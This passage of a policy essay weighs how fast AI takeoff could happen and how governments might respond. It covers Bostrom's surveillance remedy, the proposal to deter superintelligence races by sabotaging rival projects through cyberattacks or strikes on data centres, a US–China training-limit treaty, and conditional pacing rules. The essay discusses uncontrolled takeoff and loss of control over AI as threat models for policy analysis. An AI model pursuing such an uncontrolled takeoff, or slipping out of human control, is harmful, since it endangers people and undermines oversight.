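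The last feature explains why the number of people with access matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who can use a dangerous technology has an independent one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them uses it that year is about 0.01%. With a million people it is 9.5%, and with ten million it is 63%. A forecaster who expects AI to give many people such a technology should worry about a slow takeoff too, because it leaves more years in which someone could use the technology.

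Bostrom's most controversial remedy combines stronger global governance with preventive policing, which could require constant surveillance of everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that the same system could keep a tyranny in power forever, and he doesn't claim that people should build it now. LEAP's 25% forecast makes this danger harder to dismiss, since rapid AI progress might create the need for surveillance and also make the governments running it less trustworthy.

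A further objection is that some inventions can protect people from others. Vaccines, better locks and software that finds security flaws all reduce the harm that existing technology can do. Governments could therefore speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones, as Bostrom recommends where possible. His argument remains strongest for technologies that are cheap to use and very hard to defend against. Nobody has shown that AI will make such a technology widely available, so the hypothesis is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't support a particular probability.

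### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to manage dangers that come from states rather than individuals. According to the summary in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), the paper argues that one state's dominance through AI, or its loss of control over AI, would threaten other states so seriously that they need a new security regime.

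Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state made a dangerous bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if necessary, bomb data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The proposal also includes controls on AI chips and better protection against model theft, which would slow the spread of dangerous abilities to terrorists and other states.

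The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack as long as some of its weapons survive, but it has to sabotage a superintelligence project before the project succeeds. If spies need four months to recognise the danger and their government needs two more to act, deterrence can work against a two-year takeoff but not a three-month one. A software-only intelligence explosion would be especially hard to spot, because it wouldn't require new data centres.

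A slow takeoff has a different problem, since it may never include an obvious moment to act. Unlike a nuclear strike, a dangerous AI project can be mistaken for an ordinary company training its next model. Unless governments agree on where the limit lies, one might attack over something its rival considered harmless. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders for OpenAI and found deep uncertainty among them about AI itself. One retired general said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

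Defenders of deterrence by sabotage can reply that states don't need perfect information if the fear of sabotage makes everyone more cautious early on. Rivals could also act against large training runs before takeoff begins. This is plausible, but it means attacking because of a forecast rather than proof, and sabotage may only delay a project whose researchers and methods survive. A forecaster who believes in this kind of deterrence should assign a lower probability to an uncontrolled takeoff but may also have to assign a higher one to war.

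Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement instead. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people keep access to safe existing AI. The plan depends on verification because the two countries don't trust each other. Inspectors would face some of the same difficulties as spies, but they would have permission to inspect sites. Verification is probably less difficult than reaching the agreement before either side thinks it is about to win.

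### Whether institutions could respond in time

The record of AI governance before 2026 isn't encouraging. Druzin and colleagues describe how prominent figures called in March 2023 for a six-month pause, which didn't happen. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, but the Trump administration revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024, but it doesn't specifically address extinction. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk, even without scientific certainty, though such a duty doesn't in itself provide inspectors or deadlines.

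In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for the industry to pace development, major companies signed an accord with the White House, and the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. These steps came within three months of the July attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that companies and governments can at least begin to coordinate in that time. But the accord is voluntary, and a dialogue doesn't commit either country to slow development. A takeoff lasting several years might leave time to turn these first steps into enforceable rules, but one lasting a few months probably wouldn't.

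The Delphi researchers doubt that voluntary action will be enough. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. National rules have a similar weakness because, as MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out, dangerous AI could still come from a country without them.

Agreeing on a response before an emergency can save time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, interprets "pacing" as a set of conditional rules for automated AI research. Policymakers would identify which kinds of automation are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to move staff and computing power away from that research. Those resources could instead go toward useful applications, making further automation safer, or helping society withstand AI's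 effects.

This is much closer to controlling takeoff speed than a rule about public releases is, because it applies to research inside companies. It also shortens the political part of the response, but someone still has to detect when a company crosses the threshold. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks and still left the size of the acceleration very uncertain. In a three-month takeoff, a study of that length would finish about two weeks before the end.
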